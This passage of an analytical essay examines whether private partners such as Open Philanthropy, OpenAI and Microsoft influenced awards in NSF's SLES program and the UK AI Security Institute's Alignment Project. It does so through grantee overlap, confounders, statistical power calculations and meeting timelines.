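SLES grantees have much clearer ties to NSF. Three of the 21 speakers, Madhur Behl, Weiming Xiang and Andreas Malikopoulos, also lead projects on the CPS list, as does Vamvoudakis, and all four have CPS award numbers from 2022 or earlier. Sharon Li is an even better example, because NSF was evidently willing to fund Li on a closely related subject with public money alone. According to UW–Madison's *CS Professor Sharon Li wins NSF CAREER award* (2023), Li won a 2023 grant from NSF's Robust Intelligence program, which has no private partner, for "Foundations of Human-Centered Machine Learning in the Wild". Wisconsin's SLES project is "Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild".

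### What an overlap would mean

Suppose six of the 11 leads had turned out to be earlier grantees of Open Philanthropy. NSF staff might have favored people the partner liked, or reviewers and the philanthropy might have independently recognized the same good researchers. The field might also be small. If 100 people could credibly lead a safety project and the partner had already funded half of them, choosing leads at random would produce an overlap of about 50 percent. Chance overlap is a real concern with Open Philanthropy, which Transformer calls the largest philanthropic funder in the area.

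The overlap is high in Canada's part of the Alignment Project, where three of the four grantees already held CIFAR's AI chairs. CIFAR may have preferred people it knew, but the overlap could also arise because it could choose only among applicants in Canada, and its chairs are meant for leading AI researchers there. Without the list of Canadian applicants, we can't tell how many rejected applicants also held chairs.

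Some researchers funded by a philanthropy also win awards from programs that it did not help to pay for. Surya Ganguli of Stanford is on the 2022 list and later won an Alignment Project grant with Eva Silverstein, but UK AISI does not name Open Philanthropy among the project's backers. Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* places Li, who has an SLES award, in that philanthropy's AI Safety Science program. Schmidt Sciences backs the Alignment Project but not SLES. Favoritism by a co-funder cannot explain either overlap. If such cases are common, an overlap between a program's awardees and its co-funder's grantees is weaker evidence of favoritism.

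A low overlap doesn't rule out influence by the partner. Open Philanthropy could have had a large influence with zero overlap if it shaped the call to reach control theorists it had never funded. The guest list for the SLES meeting suggests the two groups were quite separate. The only person there from the 2022 list, Greg Durrett of the University of Texas, was an invited outsider who led the discussion of attacks and defenses and gave no grantee talk.

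Grants databases leave out some ties, so an analyst who records only grantees' earlier funding would miss them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is one of the expert advisers who, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), guide the Alignment Project's "direction and research focus", and his nonprofit, LawZero, won a grant from the project. AISI has also recruited senior former employees of OpenAI. Neither fact shows that anyone got special treatment, and Bengio's tie is to the program rather than to a company.

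### Who is new to AI safety?

A co-funder might still have made a difference by attracting newcomers, meaning people who had published nothing on AI safety before the call opened. The Alignment Project's economists, physicists and statisticians seem likely to be newcomers. In the call, the UK AI Security Institute said it hoped for experts "who may never have considered this topic before". The institute also asked for ideas from theoretical economics in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Its own wording could explain why economists applied, whatever its partners wanted.

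Some apparent newcomers have done related work before. Ganguli's 2022 grant was for interpretability research on alignment, though an analyst who went by discipline would count him as a physicist from outside the field. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed a method for training neural networks, so she is not new to machine learning, though she may be new to alignment. Job titles are not enough to classify the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris or the statistician John Duchi. They count as newcomers only if a search of their papers from before July 30, 2025 finds no safety work under the chosen definition.

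Other winners clearly worked in AI safety. LawZero exists to build safe AI, and the ELLIS Institute's three grantees all ran AI safety groups, one with "AI Safety and Alignment" in its name.

Whether the SLES teams are new to AI safety depends almost entirely on how the field is defined. The ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* reports that all four members of Alur's team had already collaborated on the safety of learning-enabled systems. Naira Hovakimyan's project at Illinois extends her existing control methods, and Tucker connects it to her work on learning systems that aviation regulators could certify for drones. These researchers were working on AI safety before SLES existed if the field is defined broadly. If it covers only advanced AI that pursues unintended goals, most of them would be newcomers, and some might still be outside the field after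 three years of SLES funding.

The Systemic Safety Grants, which had no co-funder, brought in a different sort of outsider. On the UK AI Security Institute's list, universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newton's Tree, and the research center of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. In SLES, which excluded companies, every lead is a university. The systemic grantees also include Gina Neff, who studies AI and work, and the philosopher Ruth Chang, who shares a project on hard choices with the roboticist Nick Hawes.

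Publications are a poor guide to the experience of people like these. An engineer at a safety regulator may have spent 20 years preventing explosions without writing a paper, so a publication search would not distinguish them from someone who had never thought about safety. Job histories and technical guidance are better evidence for practitioners. An analyst should also record whether someone is new to AI separately from whether they are new to safety, because the regulator's engineers may be new to AI, while a machine learning theorist in the Alignment Project may be new to safety.

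The British awards are not evidence that newcomers need a co-funder. AISI attracted social scientists and practitioners with public money alone, and it sought different kinds of expertise in its two calls. Showing that private partners bring in more newcomers would require checking all the grantees of both programs, preferably with the Challenge Fund as a closer comparison.

### New research or a new label

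A grant can bring a person into a field without changing what that person does. Hovakimyan's SLES project uses her established L1 adaptive control system, and one of her two partners is a former postdoc from her lab. The other, Shenlong Wang, is a computer scientist who will work on measuring uncertainty in what robots perceive. If the project's papers combine perception and control in ways that her earlier ones did not, SLES will have supported a change in her research. If they apply the same controller to another aircraft, it will mostly have supported a continuation of her earlier work, though that could still be good safety research.

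*We have no Science of safe AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, describes a more worrying kind of relabeling called "safety-washing", in which better capabilities are misleadingly presented as progress on safety. Silverstein and Ganguli's project shows how to check for it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they will test whether their training method converges faster and performs better, and whether it can steer a model away from misaligned solutions. Papers that reported only the speed would be hard to distinguish from ordinary machine learning research, but a paper that measured misalignment under different training methods would be clear evidence of a new line of work.

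One test of Bergemann and Morris's work is to replace "AI system" with "employee" in each theorem. If nothing else has to change, they have probably applied existing economics to a new example. But they also plan to study "memory design", which relies on developers being able to make an AI system forget things. Employers can't do that to employees, so those results would be harder to dismiss as existing economics with a new label.

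The proposals are weak evidence of a change, because after four weeks of help from UK AISI staff, an economist with no real interest in alignment could probably have described the project in the vocabulary of alignment research.

With enough papers, an analyst can measure the change. Let g be the average similarity of a grantee's papers to a fixed set of AI safety papers, and let u be the same average for similar researchers without a grant. Then:

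change linked to the grant = (g after − g before) − (u after − u before)

Suppose a grantee's similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.30, while that of the unfunded researchers rises from 0.10 to 0.22. Only 0.08 of the grantee's 0.20 increase exceeds the general trend. The trend has to be subtracted because people also move toward AI safety without a co-funder. For example, CPS-VO's list shows Mengdi Wang of Princeton presenting "Principled Decoding for LLM Alignment" under an award from CPS, which is solely publicly funded.

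Similar wording can come from relabeling, so someone also has to read the papers for new methods, experiments and collaborators. The assessment will take time, because the ELLIS grant runs for two years and a paper that appears a few months after an award probably describes research that began before it. The most convincing sign that a newcomer has changed fields would be that they keep publishing safety papers after the grant ends.

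## Why a difference in awards does not by itself show influence

Suppose a careful comparison found that a co-funded program had a clearly different mix of topics, universities and researchers from a solely publicly funded one. Someone who suspected the co-funder could then argue:

1. The portfolios differ by more than chance would explain.
2. The calls were comparable.
3. The applicants were alike.
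4. Nothing else that affects awards differed between the programs.
5. So the co-funder caused the difference.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, because together they rule out any other explanation for the difference. But each premise is doubtful for the British and American programs. The usual problem is a confounder, something that affects both whether a program has a co-funder and what it funds. A confounder can make a co-funder appear to have influence when it had none, or hide real influence.

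### Award size and government priorities

Even when two calls cover the same subject, the size of the grants can affect which topics get funded. Suppose a mathematical study of training needs one postdoc and £150,000, while an experiment that trains large models costs £600,000. An agency that caps its grants at £200,000 will get few proposals for such experiments. If it later raises the cap to £1 million and looks for partners to share the cost, it will fund more of them, and a company that joins as a partner will seem to have asked for them.

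The length of a grant can also make awards differ. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Four months is enough for a professor who already has a team, but not for one who has to hire a postdoc first. AISI's awards could therefore differ from its partners' even if everyone involved wanted the same research.

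Government priorities can change the call for proposals and the list of partners. In 2024, AISI's priority was systemic safety, and UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* proposed about 20 exploratory grants, with larger ones to follow. In March 2025, a month after AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), opened the Challenge Fund. In its press release, DSIT (2025) asked for "clear, tangible security solutions" and connected the fund to the government's plan to speed up AI adoption. By July, AISI's biggest grant program was about alignment.

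Over the same months, ministers were building closer relations with AI companies. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers data centers, public services and economic growth as well as safety. A government with this policy might well seek the companies' money for research and also take more interest in the models they build. Its co-funded program would then fund more research on models than its older public program, even if no company had asked for it.

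### Who applied

The Systemic Safety Grants and the Alignment Project drew on different pools of applicants. Only the systemic grants required applicants to be based in the UK, and according to My Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, AISI expected interest in them from fields such as education, digital media and the democratic process. Even if the same reviewers had judged both sets of proposals by the same standards, they would have picked different topics.

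Some differences between applicants are part of a co-funder's influence, though, and correcting for them would be a mistake. If a researcher applied because Anthropic was a partner, that application is a result of Anthropic's influence. AISI's residence rule also affects who can apply, but that effect has nothing to do with the partners.

It is hard to tell these motives apart. A forum post, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, encouraged founders to apply to the Alignment Project and mentioned the size of the grants and collaborators including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A founder who read it might have applied for the money, for the connection to those companies, or for neither reason. Google DeepMind isn't on UK AISI's published list of backers, although one of the project's advisers, Sydney Levine, was a visiting scientist there. The company's name may therefore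 have attracted applicants to a program it did not fund. AISI could have learned a lot by asking applicants whether they would have applied if the government had paid for everything.

### Time, reviewers and the partners' own choices

The shift of AI research toward language models between 2019 and 2026 can also look like influence. Suppose an agency without a partner would have given 10 percent of its safety awards to language models in 2021 and 40 percent in 2025. Comparing a co-funded portfolio from 2025 with a public one from 2021 would then show a difference of 30 percentage points even if the partners had no influence. In Britain, the deadline for the co-funded program was nearly ten months after the Systemic Safety Grants deadline, so any trend in the field over those months would look like an effect of the partners.

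The reviewers changed too. Outside reviewers screened the initial proposals for the Systemic Safety Grants, but UK AISI told applicants to the Alignment Project that its own Research Sponsors would do this. If it kept to that plan, AISI's staff made about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections. Whoever funds the program, alignment specialists may see more promise in an abstract proposal about training than a panel of engineers and industry experts would.

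The most serious confounder is that partners choose which programs to join. Suppose ten public programs give 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 percent of their awards to research on language models. A company that likes this research joins the two programs that fund the most of it, and doesn't change their awards. The two co-funded programs then average 47.5 percent and the other eight average 22.5 percent. Including more programs in the comparison wouldn't remove this bias, because the company would still join the ones it liked best.

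A partner that joins late can choose with even more information. When OpenAI announced its grant, it praised AISI's "large pool of proposals" that had already undergone expert review. If a partner can judge which projects are likely to win awards before it commits money, it may join because of those projects rather than influence their selection.

### Influence that a comparison would miss

Confounders can also hide influence. If P is a topic's share in the public comparator, and W and A are again its shares with and without the partner, then:

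W − P = (W − A) + (A − P)

The left side is the difference an analyst can observe, and A − P is the error from using an imperfect comparator. If W and P are both 40 percent, the portfolios look the same. But if the agency alone would have given the topic 20 percent, the partner added 20 points. The observed difference is zero only because the comparator was also 20 points too high for some other reason, such as being two years newer.

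The comparator may also be too high because the partner had already influenced the agency's staff. OpenAI had a partnership with AISI before it joined the Alignment Project, and DSIT proposed in the memorandum to expand that partnership with a program for sharing technical information. If those contacts also affected the Challenge Fund, a comparison of the two programs would show only the additional effect of OpenAI's money.

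A partner could also get one project replaced with another on the same topic. For example, a company might object to a study of dangerous behavior in its own products, and the agency might fund a study of an older, freely available model instead. Both would count as evaluations of language models under almost any codebook, so the topic shares would stay the same. This kind of influence would probably worry the public most.

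The Alignment Project's rules left funding partners some room to influence awards. UK AISI told applicants that both it and the partners could remove applications that failed due diligence, the checks on an organization's finances and legal status. There is no sign that a partner used this power to remove a project it disliked. If one had, comparing award lists would probably not reveal it.

### How many awards a comparison needs

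Chance is a serious alternative explanation because the portfolios are small. Suppose a topic's true share is 20 percent in the public program and 40 percent in the co-funded one. A standard test at the 5 percent level would report a difference only 5 percent of the time if there were none. Analysts usually also want 80 percent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time. The number of awards needed on each side is approximately:

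n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.4, the expression in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4, and the denominator is 0.04. So n is 7.84 × 0.4 / 0.04, or about 79. A slightly different version of the formula gives 82, so a fair target is 80 awards in each group.

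None of the available pairs comes close. When the two sides are unequal, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The power is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 0.2/SE − 1.96. The table applies this to the same 20-point difference.

| Co-funded awards | Public awards | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Target: 80 | 80 | 80% |
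| Alignment Project: 60 | Systemic Safety Grants: 20 | 45% |
| NSF's fairness program with Amazon, all cohorts: 34 | First round of its comparator, as planned: 10 | 26% |
| First round of SLES: 11 | A matched set: 11 | 18% |

These percentages are too high because the formula is an approximation that is unreliable for small numbers. For SLES, Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, would detect the difference only about 7 percent of the time.

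With 20 public awards, the power could not exceed about 61 percent, however many awards the Alignment Project made. With 60 Alignment Project awards and 20 public ones, 80 percent power would require the topic's share to be a little over half in the co-funded program if it were 20 percent in the public one.

Differences that reach significance in small samples also tend to be exaggerated. With 11 awards on each side, the smallest gap that is significant in the exact test is five awards to none, or 45 percentage points. If the true difference were 20 points, every significant result in the right direction would be more than twice that size. An analyst who tested ten unrelated topics with no true differences would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference.

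The award list is complete rather than a sample, so no statistical test would be necessary if the question were only what NSF funded. But influence concerns how a program chooses. With different reviewers or a different week for the panel meeting, some of the 11 winners would have been different, and the test estimates how much of the gap could come from that kind of luck.

### Designs that would do better

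A before-and-after comparison follows one program as a partner joins or leaves. The agency, the staff and most of the call stay the same, which removes several confounders. The Alignment Project looked like a good case because OpenAI and Microsoft joined after the first-round deadline and before a planned second round, but that second round now looks unlikely.

Even a second round of 60 awards would have had only about 69 percent power to detect a change from 20 to 40 percent. The analyst would also have had to subtract the field's trend over the same months, which adds uncertainty. There may be another chance if the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covers alignment without private money in one of the academic grant programs it still expects to run, because that would show what AISI chooses after the partners have left.

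Another design follows applicants whom AISI rejected for its earlier grants and then encouraged to apply to the Alignment Project. AISI may have judged some of their ideas twice, first without private partners and then with them. If results improved much more for proposals on a partner's favorite topics than for the others, the partner would be one possible reason.

Many people could have moved to the Alignment Project from other programs. Besides the rejected Systemic Safety applicants, the UK AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported over a hundred applications in that fund's first three months. But some of these applicants would have had little time to move. The Institute allowed up to four weeks for shortlisting, so someone who applied to the Challenge Fund on its last day, August 1, might not have heard until August 29, 12 days before the Alignment Project's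 deadline. Anyone who reached the full application stage could have waited until October for an answer and missed the deadline.

The number of awards would also be small. If 50 rejected applicants moved and won at the overall rate of 7.5 percent, they would have received about four grants. The reviewers' scores would be more useful, because every proposal has one. But applicants could have improved their proposals between the two attempts, and many systemic proposals would have scored badly only because they weren't about alignment.

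A third possibility is to compare proposals just above and below the funding line, among the 101 that reached the Alignment Project's final stage. Two proposals with nearly equal scores should have a similar chance of funding whatever their topic. If proposals on a partner's favorite topic often won with scores slightly below the line, while others lost with scores above it, something other than the scores affected the decision. That could be the partner's influence, or the agency's wish to avoid funding several versions of the same idea. The scores would have to be AISI's own, since a partner's scores might already reflect its preferences.

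The same ranking could show the effect of the bigger budget. At the average grant of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the £12 million added later would have paid for the other 27. If AISI funded projects in order of rank, comparing the topics of the top 33 with those of the next 27 would show what kind of research the extra money paid for.

Awards could also be grouped by the partner that paid for them. Canada's four awards are the only clear example, and they are too few for a statistical comparison. It might be possible to group the whole portfolio this way, because UK AISI told applicants that each grant agreement would be between the funder or funders and the host organization. Every grantee's institution should therefore have a contract that names who is paying. A list of payers would show whether partners chose different projects, but not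 what AISI would have funded without them.

### When did OpenAI and Microsoft get involved?

The government announced OpenAI and Microsoft as partners more than five months after the first deadline. These are the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2025 | The government and OpenAI sign their memorandum |
| July 30 | The Alignment Project opens |
| September 10 | Deadline for initial proposals |
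| October 14 | The AI minister meets OpenAI and, separately, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| October 15 | Deadline for full proposals |
| November 5 to 19 | Period in which AISI planned to announce its decisions |
| February 19, 2026 | AISI's new partners and the 60 awards become public |

This order of events makes it unlikely that either company's money affected the call or who applied. But OpenAI already worked with AISI, so its ideas could have reached the people who wrote the call even if no one had discussed a grant.

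Neither the memorandum nor the record of earlier meetings shows when the talks about money began. The memorandum came nine days before the call and mentions "exploring safety research collaborations", which could cover the Alignment Project, but it does not name the project or promise any funding. In an answer to the House of Lords, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government reported six ministerial meetings with OpenAI from January to June 2025, on subjects such as support for businesses and AI in public services.

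The records for the following months are only a little more suggestive. DSIT (2025) lists OpenAI at a discussion of copyright on July 16 and at the signing on July 21. DSIT (2026) lists a meeting on October 14, the day before full proposals were due, in which OpenAI and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, discussed regulation and infrastructure. Narayan met Renaissance Philanthropy the same day to discuss philanthropy and AI adoption. The organization later joined the coalition and now helps administer OpenAI's grant.

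The two meetings are not enough to show that the minister arranged the grant that day. Narayan met more than a dozen other companies, investors and universities in the week before, and the two meetings are listed separately, with different purposes. Microsoft's entries from July to November concern the technology industry, AI adoption, copyright, skills and the national budget. None of the entries for either company over those months mentions the Alignment Project.

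However, the meeting descriptions are so short that an omission means little. For example, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Anthropic on July 30, the day AISI launched the Alignment Project with Anthropic as a founding partner. DSIT gives the purpose as "Meeting to discuss AI."

The officials most likely to have negotiated the grants are also missing from these records. DSIT publishes the external meetings of its permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, and of the government's chief scientific adviser, but not those of the AISI staff who run grant programs. Public records therefore don't show when the talks began. They could have begun before the call opened or after the reviewers had finished.

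Given the timing, the partners could still have influenced the final choice from the 101 shortlisted proposals. If AISI kept to its schedule, it would have told some winners in November, when it had announced only £15 million, and more after the new money arrived. This would fit OpenAI's statement that it was paying for projects AISI had already vetted. If AISI instead told all 60 winners at once in the new year, the partners might have had more time to affect the ranking. The grantees could help settle this by publishing the dates of their offer letters.

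OpenAI's money could pay for about 12 projects. Its effect would be largest if all of them were on the topic OpenAI favors most and replaced projects on other topics. That topic's share would then rise by 20 points, for instance from 20 to 40 percent. A comparison with the 20 Systemic Safety Grants would miss a difference of that size more than half the time. Even this rough limit cannot be calculated for Microsoft, because the UK government did not give a separate amount for Microsoft's contribution.

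### Records that funders could release

Most of these questions would be easy to answer with documents that the agencies or their partners probably have.

| Record | What an analyst could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Applications by topic at each stage | Whether a topic was common among applicants or did unusually well in selection |
| Scores, with each partner's kept separate | Whether a partner's scores changed the list of winners |
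| Dates of first contact, agreement and final ranking | Which decisions a partner could have affected |
| Drafts of the call, with partners' comments | Who asked for which rules and topics |
| The payer and amount for each award | Whether partners paid for their own favorites |
| Applications that a partner asked to remove, and why | Whether a partner blocked projects |

Counting topics would take little work for the Alignment Project. Applicants had to choose the research area that best fit their proposal on the application form, so AISI could count the 800 applications by topic without rereading them. Some applicants may have chosen the wrong area, but none of them knew who would win when they chose.

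Counts for the shortlist would also show how much the partners could have influenced the final selection. Suppose 30 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were about economics. With 60 awards to make, the final share of economics could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent. If the actual share were close to 30 percent, it would roughly match the shortlist, leaving little difference for a partner's preference for economics to explain.

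Agencies have reasons to keep some of this private, since rejected proposals contain unpublished ideas that a competitor could use. That is a good reason to withhold the proposals, but not the totals. If only two people applied in some area, the agency could combine that area's total with a neighboring area's so that nobody could identify the applicants.

Scores are more sensitive. Reviewers may be less frank if they expect outsiders to study their scores, and with only 101 finalists, an outsider might guess which score belonged to whom. An agency could avoid both problems by giving the full data to one independent researcher, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. NSF has already let the SLES partners see proposals and anonymized reviews, and UK AISI required applicants to let its funding partners process the data in their forms. That consent doesn't cover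 independent researchers, but AISI could add them by putting one sentence in its next form.

Partners may object to the release of drafts and agreements, and some might refuse to join a program that published them. NSF printed many of Amazon's terms in its public calls and the partnership still lasted through 2022, which suggests that this risk is easy to exaggerate, although other partners might not accept the same openness. An agency could require publication from the start, and a partner that wanted no say in the awards would have little to lose by agreeing.
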